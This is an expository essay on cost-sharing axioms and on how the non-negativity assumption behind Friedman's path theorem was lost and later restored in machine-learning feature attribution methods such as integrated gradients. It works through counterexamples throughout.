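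Suppose two agents demand 3 units and 1 unit of one good, and t units cost t², so the total cost is 16. Aumann-Shapley charges 4 per unit, so the agents pay 12 and 4. Shapley-Shubik charges agent 1 the average of the cost it adds when served first, 9, and when served second, 15, which is also 12. The two methods agree here because the cost expands to x1² + 2·x1·x2 + x2², and both split the middle term equally. Serial cost sharing divides the cost of the first two units, 4, equally between the agents, then charges agent 1 the remaining 12, so the agents pay 14 and 2.

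### Friedman's theorem

Cost-sharing methods generated by monotone paths give non-negative shares when the cost function is monotone. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Eric Friedman (2004) gives a direct proof that, in his setting, additive cost-sharing methods are sums of these path methods. In an earlier paper, he makes the role of the dummy axiom clearer, stating that any additive method that satisfies it is a weighted average of path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths. Completeness is part of the definition of a cost-sharing method.

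Additivity, dummy and completeness do not by themselves imply non-negative shares. The setting also requires that costs never fall when demands rise and that shares are never negative. The theorem describes every rule that meets the second requirement and does not apply to rules that give negative shares.

The first restriction is easier to lift. On a bounded box, adding a steep enough linear function makes any function with bounded slopes non-decreasing. Dummy, linearity and completeness fix the linear function's shares, so by linearity we can subtract them from the shares of the sum to get those of the original function. Researchers in machine learning later applied the theorem to functions that can decrease, for which the sign requirement must be narrower.

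Moulin and Vohra work with demands in whole units, which makes it easier to see what non-negativity contributes to the theorem. The possible quantities up to x form a grid, with an arrow from each point to every point that has one more unit for one agent. Linearity and dummy make agent i's share a weighted sum of the cost increases along the arrows that add a unit for i. Completeness requires the incoming and outgoing weights to have the same total at every point between zero and x.

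The weights therefore form a unit flow from zero to x. If they are all non-negative, the flow splits into monotone paths, which only run forwards. The balance condition also permits negative weights, which make the flow run backwards along their arrows.

In a coalition game, the same balance condition is the equation t · p_(t−1) = (n − t) · p_t from the uniqueness proof for the Shapley value. Each player in such a game demands a single unit, and symmetry gives the same weight to every arrow that leads to a coalition of a given size. The balance condition then has only one solution, which is positive. With larger quantities, symmetry applies only to agents whose demands are equal. An agent who wants 3 units and an agent who wants 1 can therefore have different weights, and some of these can be negative.

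The older uniqueness theorems for Aumann-Shapley prices, which are cost shares per unit demanded, also assume that prices are non-negative when costs are non-decreasing. Haimanko lists the five axioms that Billera and Heath, and separately Mirman and Tauman, used in 1982. One of them, monotonicity, requires that if the difference between two cost functions never falls as quantities rise, the first function's prices are at least as high as the second's. Setting the second function to zero everywhere gives non-negative prices for every non-decreasing cost function. Haimanko derives symmetry and dummy from two of the other axioms, but lists monotonicity as a separate axiom.

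### The decreasing serial rule

One published rule does run backwards. de Frutos (1998), in *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing under Economies of Scale*, reverses the order of Moulin and Shenker's rule and starts with the largest demand. Number the agents so that x1 ≤ ... ≤ xn. Agent n pays the average cost of n demands like their own:

C(n·xn) / n

The next largest demander pays

[C((n − 1)·x(n−1) + xn) − C(n·xn)/n] / (n − 1)

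and the rest follow in the same way. With two agents, the smaller demander simply pays whatever the larger one has left unpaid.

If agent 1 demands 3 units and agent 2 demands 1, the total cost is 16. Agent 1 pays half the cost of 6 units, or 18, which is more than the total. Agent 2's share is therefore −2, so it receives money even though its demand raised the total cost from 9 to 16.

The path for this rule first raises both agents' quantities equally to (3,3), then lowers agent 2's by 2 units to end at (3,1). At (3,3), the cost is 36 and each agent owes 18. The cost then falls to 16, and agent 2 gets the whole refund of 20 because only its quantity changes. In general, all quantities rise together to the largest demand, and then the others fall together, each stopping at its own agent's demand.

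As a path method, the rule extends to any smooth cost function, including those for different goods. It is complete and linear, satisfies dummy, and is symmetric because the path treats two agents with equal demands identically. So the four axioms that guarantee non-negative shares in monotone coalition games allow a negative share here. No average of monotone paths could give a share of −2, so this rule would contradict Friedman's theorem if the theorem did not require non-negative shares.

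De Frutos meant the rule for economies of scale, where each further unit costs less than the last. The largest demander then contributes most to the group's savings, and the rule lets that agent keep more of them. Negative shares cannot occur here. With two agents, if the larger demand is a and the smaller is b, the smaller demander pays C(a + b) − C(2a)/2. If C is concave and starts at zero, then C(2a)/2 is at most C(a), which is at most C(a + b). In de Frutos's example, demands of 50 and 3 at a cost of √t give shares of 5 and 2.28, both positive, although the smaller demander would have paid only 1.73 alone.

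Outside that domain, shares can be negative. At a cost of t², agent 2's share is negative whenever b is below about 41% of a. Hougaard and Østerdal (2007), in *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing*, say that the rule guarantees non-negative shares only for concave costs, but they define it for every non-decreasing cost function and allow shares to be any real numbers. They characterise it by additivity, a requirement that everyone pays the unit price when that price is constant, and an axiom about costs that stop rising at some level. The theorem also assumes continuity and that agents with larger demands never pay less. Without the non-negativity restriction, their rule is a legitimate additive method.

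The rule's shares also depend on the cost of units that nobody demanded. Its calculation used the cost of 6 units, although the agents demanded only 4. An additive and complete rule with non-negative shares cannot do this. If we add to C an extra cost that begins only beyond the actual demands, the agents owe nothing for it in total. Its shares must therefore add up to zero, and since none is negative, they are all zero. By additivity, the extra cost then has no effect on anyone's share. Moulin and Vohra call this property independence of irrelevant costs and credit the proof to Moulin (1995).

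The decreasing serial rule can give an agent a negative share of an extra cost. Suppose agent 1 demands 3 units, agent 2 demands 1, and each unit beyond the fourth adds an extra cost of 1. The rule charges agent 1 half the extra cost of 6 units, which is 1. The agents demand only 4 units in total, so they incur no extra cost, and agent 1's payment goes to agent 2.

Confining a path to the box between zero and the demands does not solve the problem. Suppose agent 1 wants 1 unit and agent 2 wants 2, and the cost jumps from 0 to 1 once the total reaches 2. Consider the path

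(0,0) → (1,0) → (1,1) → (0,1) → (0,2) → (1,2)

Agent 2's first unit brings the total to 2 and costs 1. Agent 1 then gives back a unit, which lowers the cost to 0, and gets a refund of 1. Agent 2's second unit raises the total to 2 again, so agent 2 pays another 1. Agent 1 then takes its unit back for free. The shares are −1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. A rule could use this path for these demands, its mirror image when the demands are swapped, and Shapley-Shubik for all others. The rule would satisfy all four axioms and ignore every irrelevant cost, but it could still give negative shares.

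### When an agent deserves to be paid

Negative shares can be fair if an agent can take part without demanding anything. *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation* (Bahel and Trudeau, 2013) studies groups in which each agent brings a technology that can lower the cost of serving the others, so an agent who demands nothing may still reduce the others' costs.

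One of their examples is a gas or oil pipeline that crosses a country on its way to a distribution centre. The country uses none of the fuel, but without its consent the consumers must use another form of transport. Suppose they want 10 units, and transport costs 1 per unit by pipeline and 3 by truck. The country's consent then lowers the total cost from 30 to 10, so the consumers can pay the country and the pipeline's owner up to 20 between them without ending up worse off. Under a rule that requires non-negative cost shares, the country could not receive any of this money.

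Such a cost function is not monotone in participation. Bahel and Trudeau assign each agent a number, which is 0 if the agent stays out, 1 if the agent takes part but demands nothing, and one higher for each unit demanded. The step from 0 to 1 never raises the cost and may lower it, while every later step leaves the cost the same or raises it. An agent's share combines the two effects, so it can be positive or negative.

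They set a separate sign condition for each effect. An agent whose demand does not affect the cost should have a share of zero or less, and an agent whose technology does not affect it should have a share of zero or more. Together with additivity and an axiom that an agent's share should not fall when their demand becomes costlier to meet, these conditions lead to the same kind of flow as in Moulin and Vohra's grid, with nonnegative weights. The country's share is negative because the cost falls along a forward path. In the quadratic example, the cost never falls as demand rises, and agent 2's share of −2 comes entirely from the path's return leg.

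### Shares that fall as demand rises

A monotone path guarantees nonnegative shares when the cost function is monotone, but an agent can sometimes still reduce their share by demanding more. Under integrated gradients, this happens with min(x1, x2) and also with the smooth function x1·x2/(x1 + x2), so it does not depend on the corner in min(x1, x2).

Its slope in x1 is x2²/(x1 + x2)², which is never negative and depends only on the ratio of the two demands. Along a straight line from zero that ratio is constant, so agent 1's Aumann-Shapley share is the demand multiplied by the slope:

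x1 · x2² / (x1 + x2)²

With x2 fixed at 1, agent 1's share is 0.25 when x1 is 1 and 0.1875 when x1 is 3, because the number of units triples while the price per unit falls to a quarter. The total cost rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so agent 2, whose demand has not changed, pays 0.5625 instead of 0.25. As x1 grows without limit, agent 1's share tends to zero and agent 2 pays almost the whole cost.

This happens because raising x1 tilts the whole line, so every unit agent 1 receives now arrives when agent 2 has relatively little. In this function, extra units for one agent add little to the cost unless the other agent also has plenty. Under Shapley-Shubik, each agent pays half the total because neither agent's demand costs anything alone, so agent 1's share rises from 0.25 to 0.375. In general, raising x_i does not change what the others have received when agent i's turn comes, so the cost that agent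 i adds cannot fall. Serial cost sharing also keeps the share from falling, because the path up to agent i's old demand stays the same when x_i rises, and the extra units can only add to the share. Friedman proved more generally that the demand-monotonic methods are those generated by demand-monotonic paths.

The decreasing serial rule is also demand monotonic for every increasing cost function, as de Frutos notes. In the quadratic example, with agent 1 demanding 3 units, agent 2's share is (3 + x2)² − 18. It rises from −9 at zero demand to −2 at 1 unit, 7 at 2 and 18 at 3, so agent 2 receives the largest payment by demanding nothing. Demand monotonicity does not prevent these negative shares because an agent with zero demand need not pay zero under this rule.

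| Method | How the agents receive their units | Shares of t² for demands 3 and 1 | Agent 1's share of x1·x2/(x1 + x2) as x1 goes from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | Equal fractions of each demand | 12 and 4 | 0.25 to 0.1875 |
| Shapley-Shubik | One agent after another, in random order | 12 and 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| Serial | Equal quantities until each demand is met | 14 and 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
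| Decreasing serial | Equal quantities up to the largest demand, then back | 18 and −2 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The choice among the first three methods depends on which other properties a rule should have. For additive methods that satisfy dummy, Friedman and Moulin resolved this choice in 1999 using scale invariance, demand monotonicity and two axioms about agents who all demand the same good. One of the two, average cost pricing, requires these agents to pay the same price per unit. The other, the upper bound axiom, limits what an agent can pay.

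Only the random order values satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity. They serve agents in full, one after another, with any probabilities for the different orders. Shapley-Shubik makes all orders equally likely. Serial cost sharing is the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity and the upper bound, and Aumann-Shapley is the only one that satisfies scale invariance and average cost pricing. No method satisfies any other combination of the four axioms.

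Choosing a different path therefore cannot repair the failure of Aumann-Shapley, because any additive method that satisfies dummy and charges one price for one good must sometimes lower an agent's share when that agent demands more. Guaranteeing the upper bound similarly requires giving up scale invariance. If agent 1 in the quadratic example demands 300 units instead of 3, agent 2 still pays 2 for a single unit under serial cost sharing, but pays 301 under both of the other methods.

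Losing scale invariance matters most when the agents' demands have no common unit. If we measure agent 2's single unit in thirds and adjust the cost function to match, the demands become 3 and 3. Equal quantities are now equal fractions of the two demands, so the serial path becomes the straight line. The serial shares change from 14 and 2 to 12 and 4, although the agents and the bill have not changed.

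Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, studies a different extension of the serial rule to several goods that is compatible with scale invariance. By Friedman and Moulin's theorem, a scale-invariant rule that agrees with serial cost sharing for a single good must violate additivity or dummy.

Under the decreasing serial rule, the choice of unit even determines which agent, if either, gets a negative share. In thirds, the shares are also 12 and 4, so the negative share disappears. In thirtieths, agent 2 has the larger demand, 30 units against 3. The path now takes agent 1 up to 30 units and back to 3, and the shares are −15 for agent 1 and 31 for agent 2.

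## How the non-negativity assumption was lost in machine learning, 2011 to 2022

Machine learning researchers adopted the condition that attributions be non-negative on monotone functions from cost sharing, but later papers dropped it. Sun and Sundararajan included it as an explicit axiom, conditional nonnegativity, in 2011. They could not build it into the setting, as economists had, because a model's output can fall as an input rises. Three papers published between 2017 and 2020 relied on the same cost-sharing theorems without the condition. Mukund Sundararajan co-wrote all four papers. In 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues published counterexamples to the claims in the three later papers.

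### Multilinear functions

Sun and Sundararajan study multilinear functions, in which no feature appears with a power above one. The firm's spending, quantity times price times exchange rate, is an example. They prove that only one rule for these functions satisfies completeness, additivity, dummy, conditional nonnegativity, affine scale invariance and anonymity, which means that renaming the features does not change their attributions. For a product of three features, feature 1 gets

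(x1 − x'1) · (2x'2·x'3 + 2x2·x3 + x'2·x3 + x2·x'3) / 6

and the other two get the corresponding amounts. In the earlier example, where the firm's spending rose by 86, this formula gives about 8.6 to quantity, 62.3 to price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both give these numbers. We can rescale every feature to go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so that each corner of the resulting box represents the coalition of features that equal 1. A multilinear function is linear in each feature, so its values at the corners determine it throughout the box. When every feature equals t, the slope in feature i is that feature's expected marginal contribution to a coalition that each other feature joins with probability t. Integrated gradients averages this slope over all t from 0 to 1, which gives the Shapley value.

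The corners also explain why attributions on monotone multilinear functions are non-negative under certain axioms when no feature decreases. Every coalition game corresponds to exactly one multilinear function on the rescaled box, up to a constant. A feature that the function ignores is a player who contributes nothing, and interchangeable features are interchangeable players. Since every feature now goes from 0 to 1, symmetry applies to every interchangeable pair, whatever their original values. By Shapley's uniqueness theorem, any rule with completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance must therefore agree with baseline Shapley on multilinear functions, so it cannot give negative values under these conditions.

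A feature whose value has not changed cannot be rescaled in this way, but its attribution is zero. Suppose feature 2 stays at b. We can split the function into its value at x2 = b and a remainder of the form (x2 − b)·g, where g does not involve x2. Measuring the distance from b in half-units divides the remainder by 2. This halves every attribution for the remainder by linearity, but leaves them all unchanged by affine scale invariance, so they must all be zero. The other part does not depend on feature 2, so the dummy axiom gives feature 2 zero attribution there too.

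This argument depends on symmetry. Lundstrom and colleagues consider a path that goes clockwise around the edge of the unit square k times, then takes the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1). For the function x1·x2, each lap adds 1 to feature 1's attribution and subtracts 1 from feature 2's, so the attributions are (1/2 + k, 1/2 − k), and a single lap is enough to give feature 2 a value of −1/2.

Sun and Sundararajan prove a more general theorem that relies on conditional nonnegativity and does not assume symmetry. They use a slightly stronger dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that has no effect between baseline and input, even if it matters elsewhere. Together with additivity and conditional nonnegativity, this axiom makes the attributions of a multilinear function an average over orders in which the features move from baseline to input. Conditional nonnegativity rules out negative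 weights on the marginal contributions. If a weight were negative, one could build a multilinear function in which only that contribution is non-zero, and it is positive. The function would never decrease as the feature increases, but the feature would get a negative attribution. They note that their proof also uses conditional nonnegativity to turn additivity into full linearity.

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley agree for every choice of baseline and input only if the function is a multilinear function plus a sum of one-feature functions. For x1·x2² with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), integrated gradients gives (1/3, 2/3) and baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2). Outside this class, which excludes almost all neural networks, the corner values no longer determine the function, and the argument from coalition games fails.

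Even when an attribution satisfies conditional nonnegativity, its sign can mislead if the features are badly chosen. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search ads and content ads. The price of a search click doubles from $1 to $2, while the number of clicks stays at 100. The price of a content click doubles from 1 cent to 2 cents, while the number of clicks rises from 100 to 10,000. Spending rises from $101 to $400. If we attribute this change to total clicks and the average price per click, the attribution to average price is about −$2,397, because the average fell from 50.5 cents to about 4. If we treat the two kinds of ad separately, the attributions to the two prices add up to $150.50. The negative attribution is consistent with conditional nonnegativity because the average price fell, even though the price of each kind of click doubled.

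Sun and Sundararajan also warn against computing a feature's attribution as the corresponding agent's cost share at the input minus its share at the baseline. This shortcut amounts to moving from the baseline back to zero and then out to the input. They reject it because it breaks affine scale invariance and their stronger dummy axiom. It can also produce the wrong sign. Agent 1's Aumann-Shapley share of x1·x2/(x1 + x2) is 0.25 at (1,1) and 0.1875 at (3,1). The shortcut would therefore give feature 1 an attribution of −0.0625 for the move from (1,1) to (3,1), although only feature 1 changed and the output rose by 0.25. Feature 2, which did not change, would get 0.3125.

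### From cost-sharing method to attribution method

Sun and Sundararajan cite Friedman's theorem and write that they suspect a similar result holds for attribution, but that none of their formal results depend on it. Their definition of a path method allows only monotone paths.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned the suspicion into a proposition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients. According to the proposition, path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so every rule that depends only on the function satisfies it. Sundararajan and colleagues cite Friedman for the proof and add that his result carries over because cost sharing is attribution with the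 baseline fixed at zero.

Lundstrom and colleagues list several differences that remain despite that correspondence. A network's baseline can lie anywhere, its output can fall as an input rises, and its slope can jump. Friedman's setting allows none of these. Shifting the baseline and adding a steep linear function, as before, handles the first two, but jumps in the slope need more care. All these differences concern the function, but Friedman also requires the attribution rule to give non-negative shares, and no change to the function can replace that requirement.

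Lundstrom and colleagues conclude from linearity and dummy that the attribution of feature i depends on the function only through its slope in feature i. If two functions have the same slope in feature i everywhere, their difference does not depend on feature i, so it adds nothing to that feature's attribution. This result is weaker than showing that the attribution is an average over monotone paths, which also requires that a positive slope never lower the feature's attribution. Friedman got that condition from non-negative shares.

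The proposition is also unclear about whether a path must be monotone. The text introduces paths that "monotonically interpolate" between baseline and input, but the formal definition requires only a smooth path from one to the other. Read literally, the proposition excludes averages of several paths, although these satisfy the same axioms. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) restated the result as a theorem about averages of path methods, still without a condition on signs.

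If the paths must be monotone, the claim is false. Lundstrom and colleagues take f = x1·x2 on the unit square, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,0), and the path

(0,0) → (0,1) → (1,1) → (1,0)

The output stays at 0 until the path reaches (0,1), then rises to 1 as feature 1 rises, and falls back to 0 as feature 2 returns to its baseline value. The attributions are (1, −1). The function is non-decreasing in each feature on the square, so no monotone path or average of monotone paths could give −1. Like any path method, the rule still satisfies every axiom in the proposition.

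The same path shows that another remark in the 2017 paper also needs monotone paths. Sundararajan and colleagues want a feature to get a non-zero attribution if it is the only one that changed and the output changed too, and they say this follows from completeness. The function x1·(1 − x2) rises from 0 to 1 between the same two points. On this path, feature 1 moves while x2 is 1 and the function is flat, so it gets 0. Feature 2 ends where it began but gets the whole increase of 1.

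These examples are no longer counterexamples if the paths may double back, but Friedman's theorem does not cover such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every rule that satisfies the axioms is an average of paths of this kind. They showed that the paths would need a limit on their length. For example, if a rule averages over paths that circle the square 2, 4, 8, 16 times and so on, in alternating directions, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, each path contributes about 1 or −1 to the average for x1·x2, so the sum does not converge.

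Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the field to path methods, then claim that integrated gradients is the only one that preserves symmetry. They acknowledge that an average of paths can also preserve it, as Shapley-Shubik does. For min(x1, x2) with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), Shapley-Shubik assigns 1/2 to each feature. But a single path can also preserve symmetry without being straight, an observation Lundstrom and colleagues credit to Lerma and Lucas (2021). One example is the serial path from cost sharing, which treats equal demands equally but bends when demands differ.

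### Adding affine scale invariance

The attributions from the path through (0,1) and (1,1) depend on the unit of feature 2. Measuring feature 2 in half-units changes x1·x2 to x1·x2/2 but leaves the baseline and input at (0,0) and (1,0), so the same path gives (1/2, −1/2). Affine scale invariance therefore excludes this rule.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) adds affine scale invariance to the claim. It states that path methods are the only ones that satisfy dummy, linearity, affine scale invariance and completeness, and again cites Friedman for the proof. The extra axiom does not replace the missing non-negativity assumption. Lundstrom and colleagues define a path on the unit square that goes once anticlockwise around the edge and then straight from (0,0) to (1,1). For any other baseline and input, they stretch and shift this path to fit the box with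 those two points as opposite corners. A change of units stretches the path and the box together, so the rule is affine scale invariant.

For x1·x2² with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the attributions build up as follows.

| Part of the path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) → (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) → (1,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) → (0,1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) → (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) → (1,1), straight | 1/3 | 2/3 |
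| Total | −2/3 | 5/3 |

Both features rise from 0 to 1, the function never falls on the way, and feature 1 still gets −2/3.

Blur Integrated Gradients, the method Xu and colleagues propose for images, also uses paths that double back. Integrated gradients with a black baseline brightens the whole image evenly. Blur Integrated Gradients instead starts from an image so blurred that it carries no information and gradually sharpens it. Xu and colleagues chose blurring because it does not create new edges or spots that the network might wrongly detect as an object, but an individual pixel can still get brighter and then darker again as the image sharpens.

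Suppose an image has a single white pixel on a large black background, and the function is the product of that pixel's brightness and the brightness of a black pixel next to it. This product never falls when either pixel gets brighter. In the fully blurred image, both pixels are nearly black. As the image sharpens, light first gathers around the white pixel, which brightens its neighbour, and then concentrates in the white pixel, which leaves the neighbour black again. The neighbour gains little attribution as it brightens, because the white pixel is still dim, and loses more as it darkens, because the white pixel is brighter by then. The neighbour's total attribution is therefore negative, and the white pixel gets the same amount with a positive sign. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give both pixels zero.

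Blurring also mixes the values of neighbouring pixels, so changing the unit of one pixel changes the paths of the pixels around it. Blur Integrated Gradients therefore lacks the affine scale invariance that path methods have according to the proposition. Its pictures are no less useful for seeing what a network responds to, but a negative value in one of them does not mean that the output falls as that pixel brightens.

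### Whether symmetry helps

The looping path gives (−1/2, 3/2) for x1·x2, although the features are interchangeable and have equal values. Symmetry, which ruled out negative weights in coalition games, therefore rules out this particular path too. The path's mirror image, with the features swapped, goes clockwise around the square and gives (4/3, −1/3) for x1·x2². Averaging the two paths' attributions for x1·x2² gives (1/3, 2/3), the same as integrated gradients, because the laps in opposite directions cancel.

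The laps cancel because both go around the same square. An anticlockwise lap around any rectangle moves a fixed amount from feature 1's attribution to feature 2's. That amount is the sum of the function's values at the top right and bottom left corners, minus the sum of its values at the other two. If the rectangle lies off the diagonal, its mirror image is a different rectangle, where the amount may be different, so the laps need not cancel.

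A direct calculation turns this into a counterexample with symmetry. On the unit square, let R be the top left quarter and R' its mirror image, the bottom right quarter. The amounts for one lap are

D(R) = f(1/2, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1/2, 1/2) + f(0, 1/2)

D(R') = f(1, 1/2) − f(1/2, 1/2) − f(1, 0) + f(1/2, 0)

Now correct integrated gradients by two laps around each quarter, anticlockwise around R and clockwise around R':

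A_1 = IG_1 − 2D(R) + 2D(R')

A_2 = IG_2 + 2D(R) − 2D(R')

For any other baseline and input, the same formulas apply to the function after its features are rescaled to go from 0 to 1. If a feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, the rescaled function does not depend on it, so both corrections are zero and only the integrated gradients term remains.

This rule satisfies all five axioms:

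- Completeness holds because the corrections to the two features cancel.
- Linearity holds because D(R) and D(R') are sums and differences of values of f.
- Dummy holds because, if f ignores either feature, the four terms of each D cancel in pairs. Only integrated gradients is left, and it gives the ignored feature zero.
- Symmetry holds because swapping the features turns D(R) into D(R'). If f is unchanged by the swap, the two are equal and the corrections vanish. When the two features have equal baselines and equal inputs, the rescaling treats them alike, so f remains symmetric.
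- Affine scale invariance holds because a change of unit or zero point does not affect the rescaled function.

For x1·x2², D(R) is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, and D(R') is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. The correction to feature 1 is −3/4 + 1/4 = −1/2, so the attributions are

(1/3 − 1/2, 2/3 + 1/2) = (−1/6, 7/6)

Feature 1 gets a negative attribution, although the function never falls on the square and both features rise.

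The decreasing serial rule had already shown that completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry do not guarantee non-negative values on monotone functions of continuous inputs, but its shares depended on the units. The new rule shows that adding affine scale invariance still does not guarantee them. On monotone multilinear functions, it necessarily gives non-negative values. For x1·x2, D(R) and D(R') are both 1/4, so the corrections cancel and each feature gets 1/2.

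The factor of 2 is convenient for this function, but any positive factor would produce a negative attribution somewhere. For example, min(2x1, 1) · max(2x2 − 1, 0) rises with feature 1 only when x1 is below 1/2 and x2 is above 1/2. The straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) never passes through that region, so integrated gradients gives (0, 1). D(R) is 1 and D(R') is 0, so replacing the factor of 2 with k gives (−k, 1 + k).

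The new rule is even a path method with a single path, which makes the laps and then follows the diagonal. The trips from (0,0) to each quarter and back along the same line cancel out. The word "monotone" is therefore necessary in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's statement that symmetry and affine scale invariance single out integrated gradients among monotone path methods.

### Reducing attribution to cost sharing

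Sundararajan and Najmi argue for uniqueness more carefully. They point out that infinitely many rules for continuous features satisfy the four standard axioms, so further axioms are needed. They then prove a reduction to cost sharing before citing a cost-sharing theorem. They claim that if a rule satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, its attributions for any function with bounded slopes are the difference between the cost shares in two cost-sharing problems.

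The proof first uses affine scale invariance to make every baseline value zero and every input value zero or more. If the function still decreases anywhere, the proof adds a steep linear function to it. Neither the sum nor the linear function ever decreases, so each could be a cost function. By linearity, the original function's attributions are the sum's attributions minus the linear function's.

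These steps are correct, but they transform only the function. Whether they yield cost shares depends on how cost shares are defined. Sundararajan and Najmi define a cost-sharing problem by its baseline, input and function, and do not specify the sign of the shares. They then borrow uniqueness theorems from Friedman and Moulin that concern rules with non-negative shares. Applying these theorems therefore requires the shares to be non-negative, which the reduction does not guarantee.

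Lundstrom and colleagues use a rule for a single feature to refute the reduction, when the reduction is read as requiring non-negative shares. The rule gives the feature f(x') − f(x), the change in the output with its sign reversed. It is linear and does not depend on units. For f(x) = x, from 0 to 1, it gives −1. Writing −1 as a difference of two non-negative shares requires subtracting a positive share, which the rule never gives for a non-decreasing cost function.

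The example refutes the reduction, but the uniqueness results may still hold. The reversed rule violates completeness, which the reduction does not assume but which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as part of the attribution problem. Each of their two uniqueness results also has an extra axiom that partly makes up for the missing assumption.

The result for baseline Shapley assumes demand monotonicity, which guarantees that attributions have the expected sign if a feature at its baseline value gets zero. The symmetric counterexample violates demand monotonicity. For x1·x2² with baseline (0,0), it gives feature 1 an attribution of 0 at the input (0,1) and −1/6 at (1,1), so the attribution falls as the feature's value rises.

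Their result for integrated gradients assumes proportionality, which is average cost pricing for features: when f depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, each unit gets the same amount. For the cube of x1 + x2 at (5,1), this means dividing 216 into 180 and 36, whereas baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Proportionality applies to few functions, but it has consequences for many others, because

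x1·x2² = [(x1 + 2x2)³ − 2(x1 + x2)³ + x1³ − 6x2³] / 6

If we count feature 2 in half-units, (x1 + 2x2)³ at (1,1) becomes the cube of the sum at (1,2), which is 27. Proportionality divides this into 9 for feature 1 and 18 for feature 2. It divides (x1 + x2)³, which is 8 at (1,1), into 4 and 4. Dummy and completeness assign all of x1³ to feature 1 and all of x2³ to feature 2. Since 6x1·x2² = (x1 + 2x2)³ − 2(x1 + x2)³ + x1³ − 6x2³, linearity gives feature 1 (9 − 8 + 1)/6 = 1/3 of x1·x2² and feature 2 (18 − 8 − 6)/6 = 2/3, so feature 1 cannot get −2/3 or −1/6.

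Every polynomial can be broken up in this way into powers of sums with positive coefficients. Proportionality therefore forces a method to agree with integrated gradients on polynomials, and so to give the right signs, without any assumption about signs. Other functions need one more condition. Either conditional nonnegativity or a requirement that two functions with nearly equal values and slopes get nearly equal attributions would be enough. Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying these axioms is therefore closer to correct than their argument for it.

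Their paper also contains a mistaken negative attribution. To contrast the two rules, the version of February 2020 gives baseline Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5 for min(x1, x2) with baseline (0,0) and input (5,1). It explains the signs by a tendency of x1 to raise the minimum and of x2 to lower it. Under the paper's definition, however, the minimum is 0 until both features have moved from their baseline values, so each should get 1/2, as in the 2017 paper's example at (1,3). The printed numbers are correct for a different game, in which an absent feature is left out of the minimum. In that game x1 alone gives 5, and adding x2 lowers the value to 1, so the game is not monotone.

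## The axiom that restores non-negative attributions, 2022 to 2025

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the path theorem in 2022 by restoring the missing assumption as an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, attributions cannot be negative if no feature lowers the output as it moves from its baseline value towards its input value. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's restatement of the repaired theorem, a rule satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The paths and their probabilities may depend on the baseline and input, but not on the function.

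Some methods not covered by the theorem still give attributions the correct sign. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) describes Guided Integrated Gradients as choosing its path by moving the features with the smallest slopes first. If each feature moves only towards its input value, the path is monotone and the usual sign argument applies. But the path depends on the function, so the method is not linear.

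### How the proof works

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the theorem for analytic functions, which have a power series around every point, but the steps below only require the function's slopes to be continuous. As we saw in cost sharing, averages of monotone path methods satisfy all four axioms. It is harder to prove the converse, that every rule satisfying the axioms is such an average.

For a fixed baseline and input, each feature can be measured by its distance from its baseline value, so that the baseline is zero and every feature that changes increases. This relabels only one pair of points, so it does not require affine scale invariance. A function that is non-decreasing from baseline to input can then be treated as a cost function, and the new axiom gives it non-negative shares. Friedman's theorem needs this non-negativity, so on these functions the rule is an average over monotone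 paths.

For any other function f, we add a steep linear function, as in cost sharing, and apply Friedman's theorem to the sum. Every path gives the linear function the same attributions as the rule does, so subtracting those attributions shows that the rule's attributions for f are the same average over paths.

The axiom also limits the attributions of functions that decrease in some feature, such as f = x1·(1 − x2), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The slope of f in feature 2 is −x1, which is never below −1 on the unit square, so adding x2 gives a function that never decreases there, x1 + x2 − x1·x2. This function rises from 0 to 1, so its attributions sum to 1. Under the axiom they are also non-negative, so they must be a and 1 − a for some a between 0 and 1. Subtracting x2, whose attributions are 0 and 1, leaves a and −a for f. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both give a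 = 1/2, but without the axiom a could be any number.

### When only one feature is monotone

A credit model may be monotone in missed payments but not in age, so the axiom as stated does not apply to it. The linearity and dummy axioms extend the guarantee to individual monotone features such as missed payments. Suppose f never falls as feature i moves from baseline to input. Adding steep enough linear terms in the other features gives a new function that never falls as any feature moves from baseline to input, so feature i's attribution in that function cannot be negative. By dummy, the added terms contribute nothing to feature i's attribution, so by linearity its attribution in f is the same.

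If feature i has not changed, the argument applies to both f and −f, so the attribution must be zero. For rules with linearity and dummy, non-decreasing positivity is therefore equivalent to Sun and Sundararajan's conditional nonnegativity. In coalition games, a rule satisfied one condition but not the other only if it violated dummy, as equal division does.

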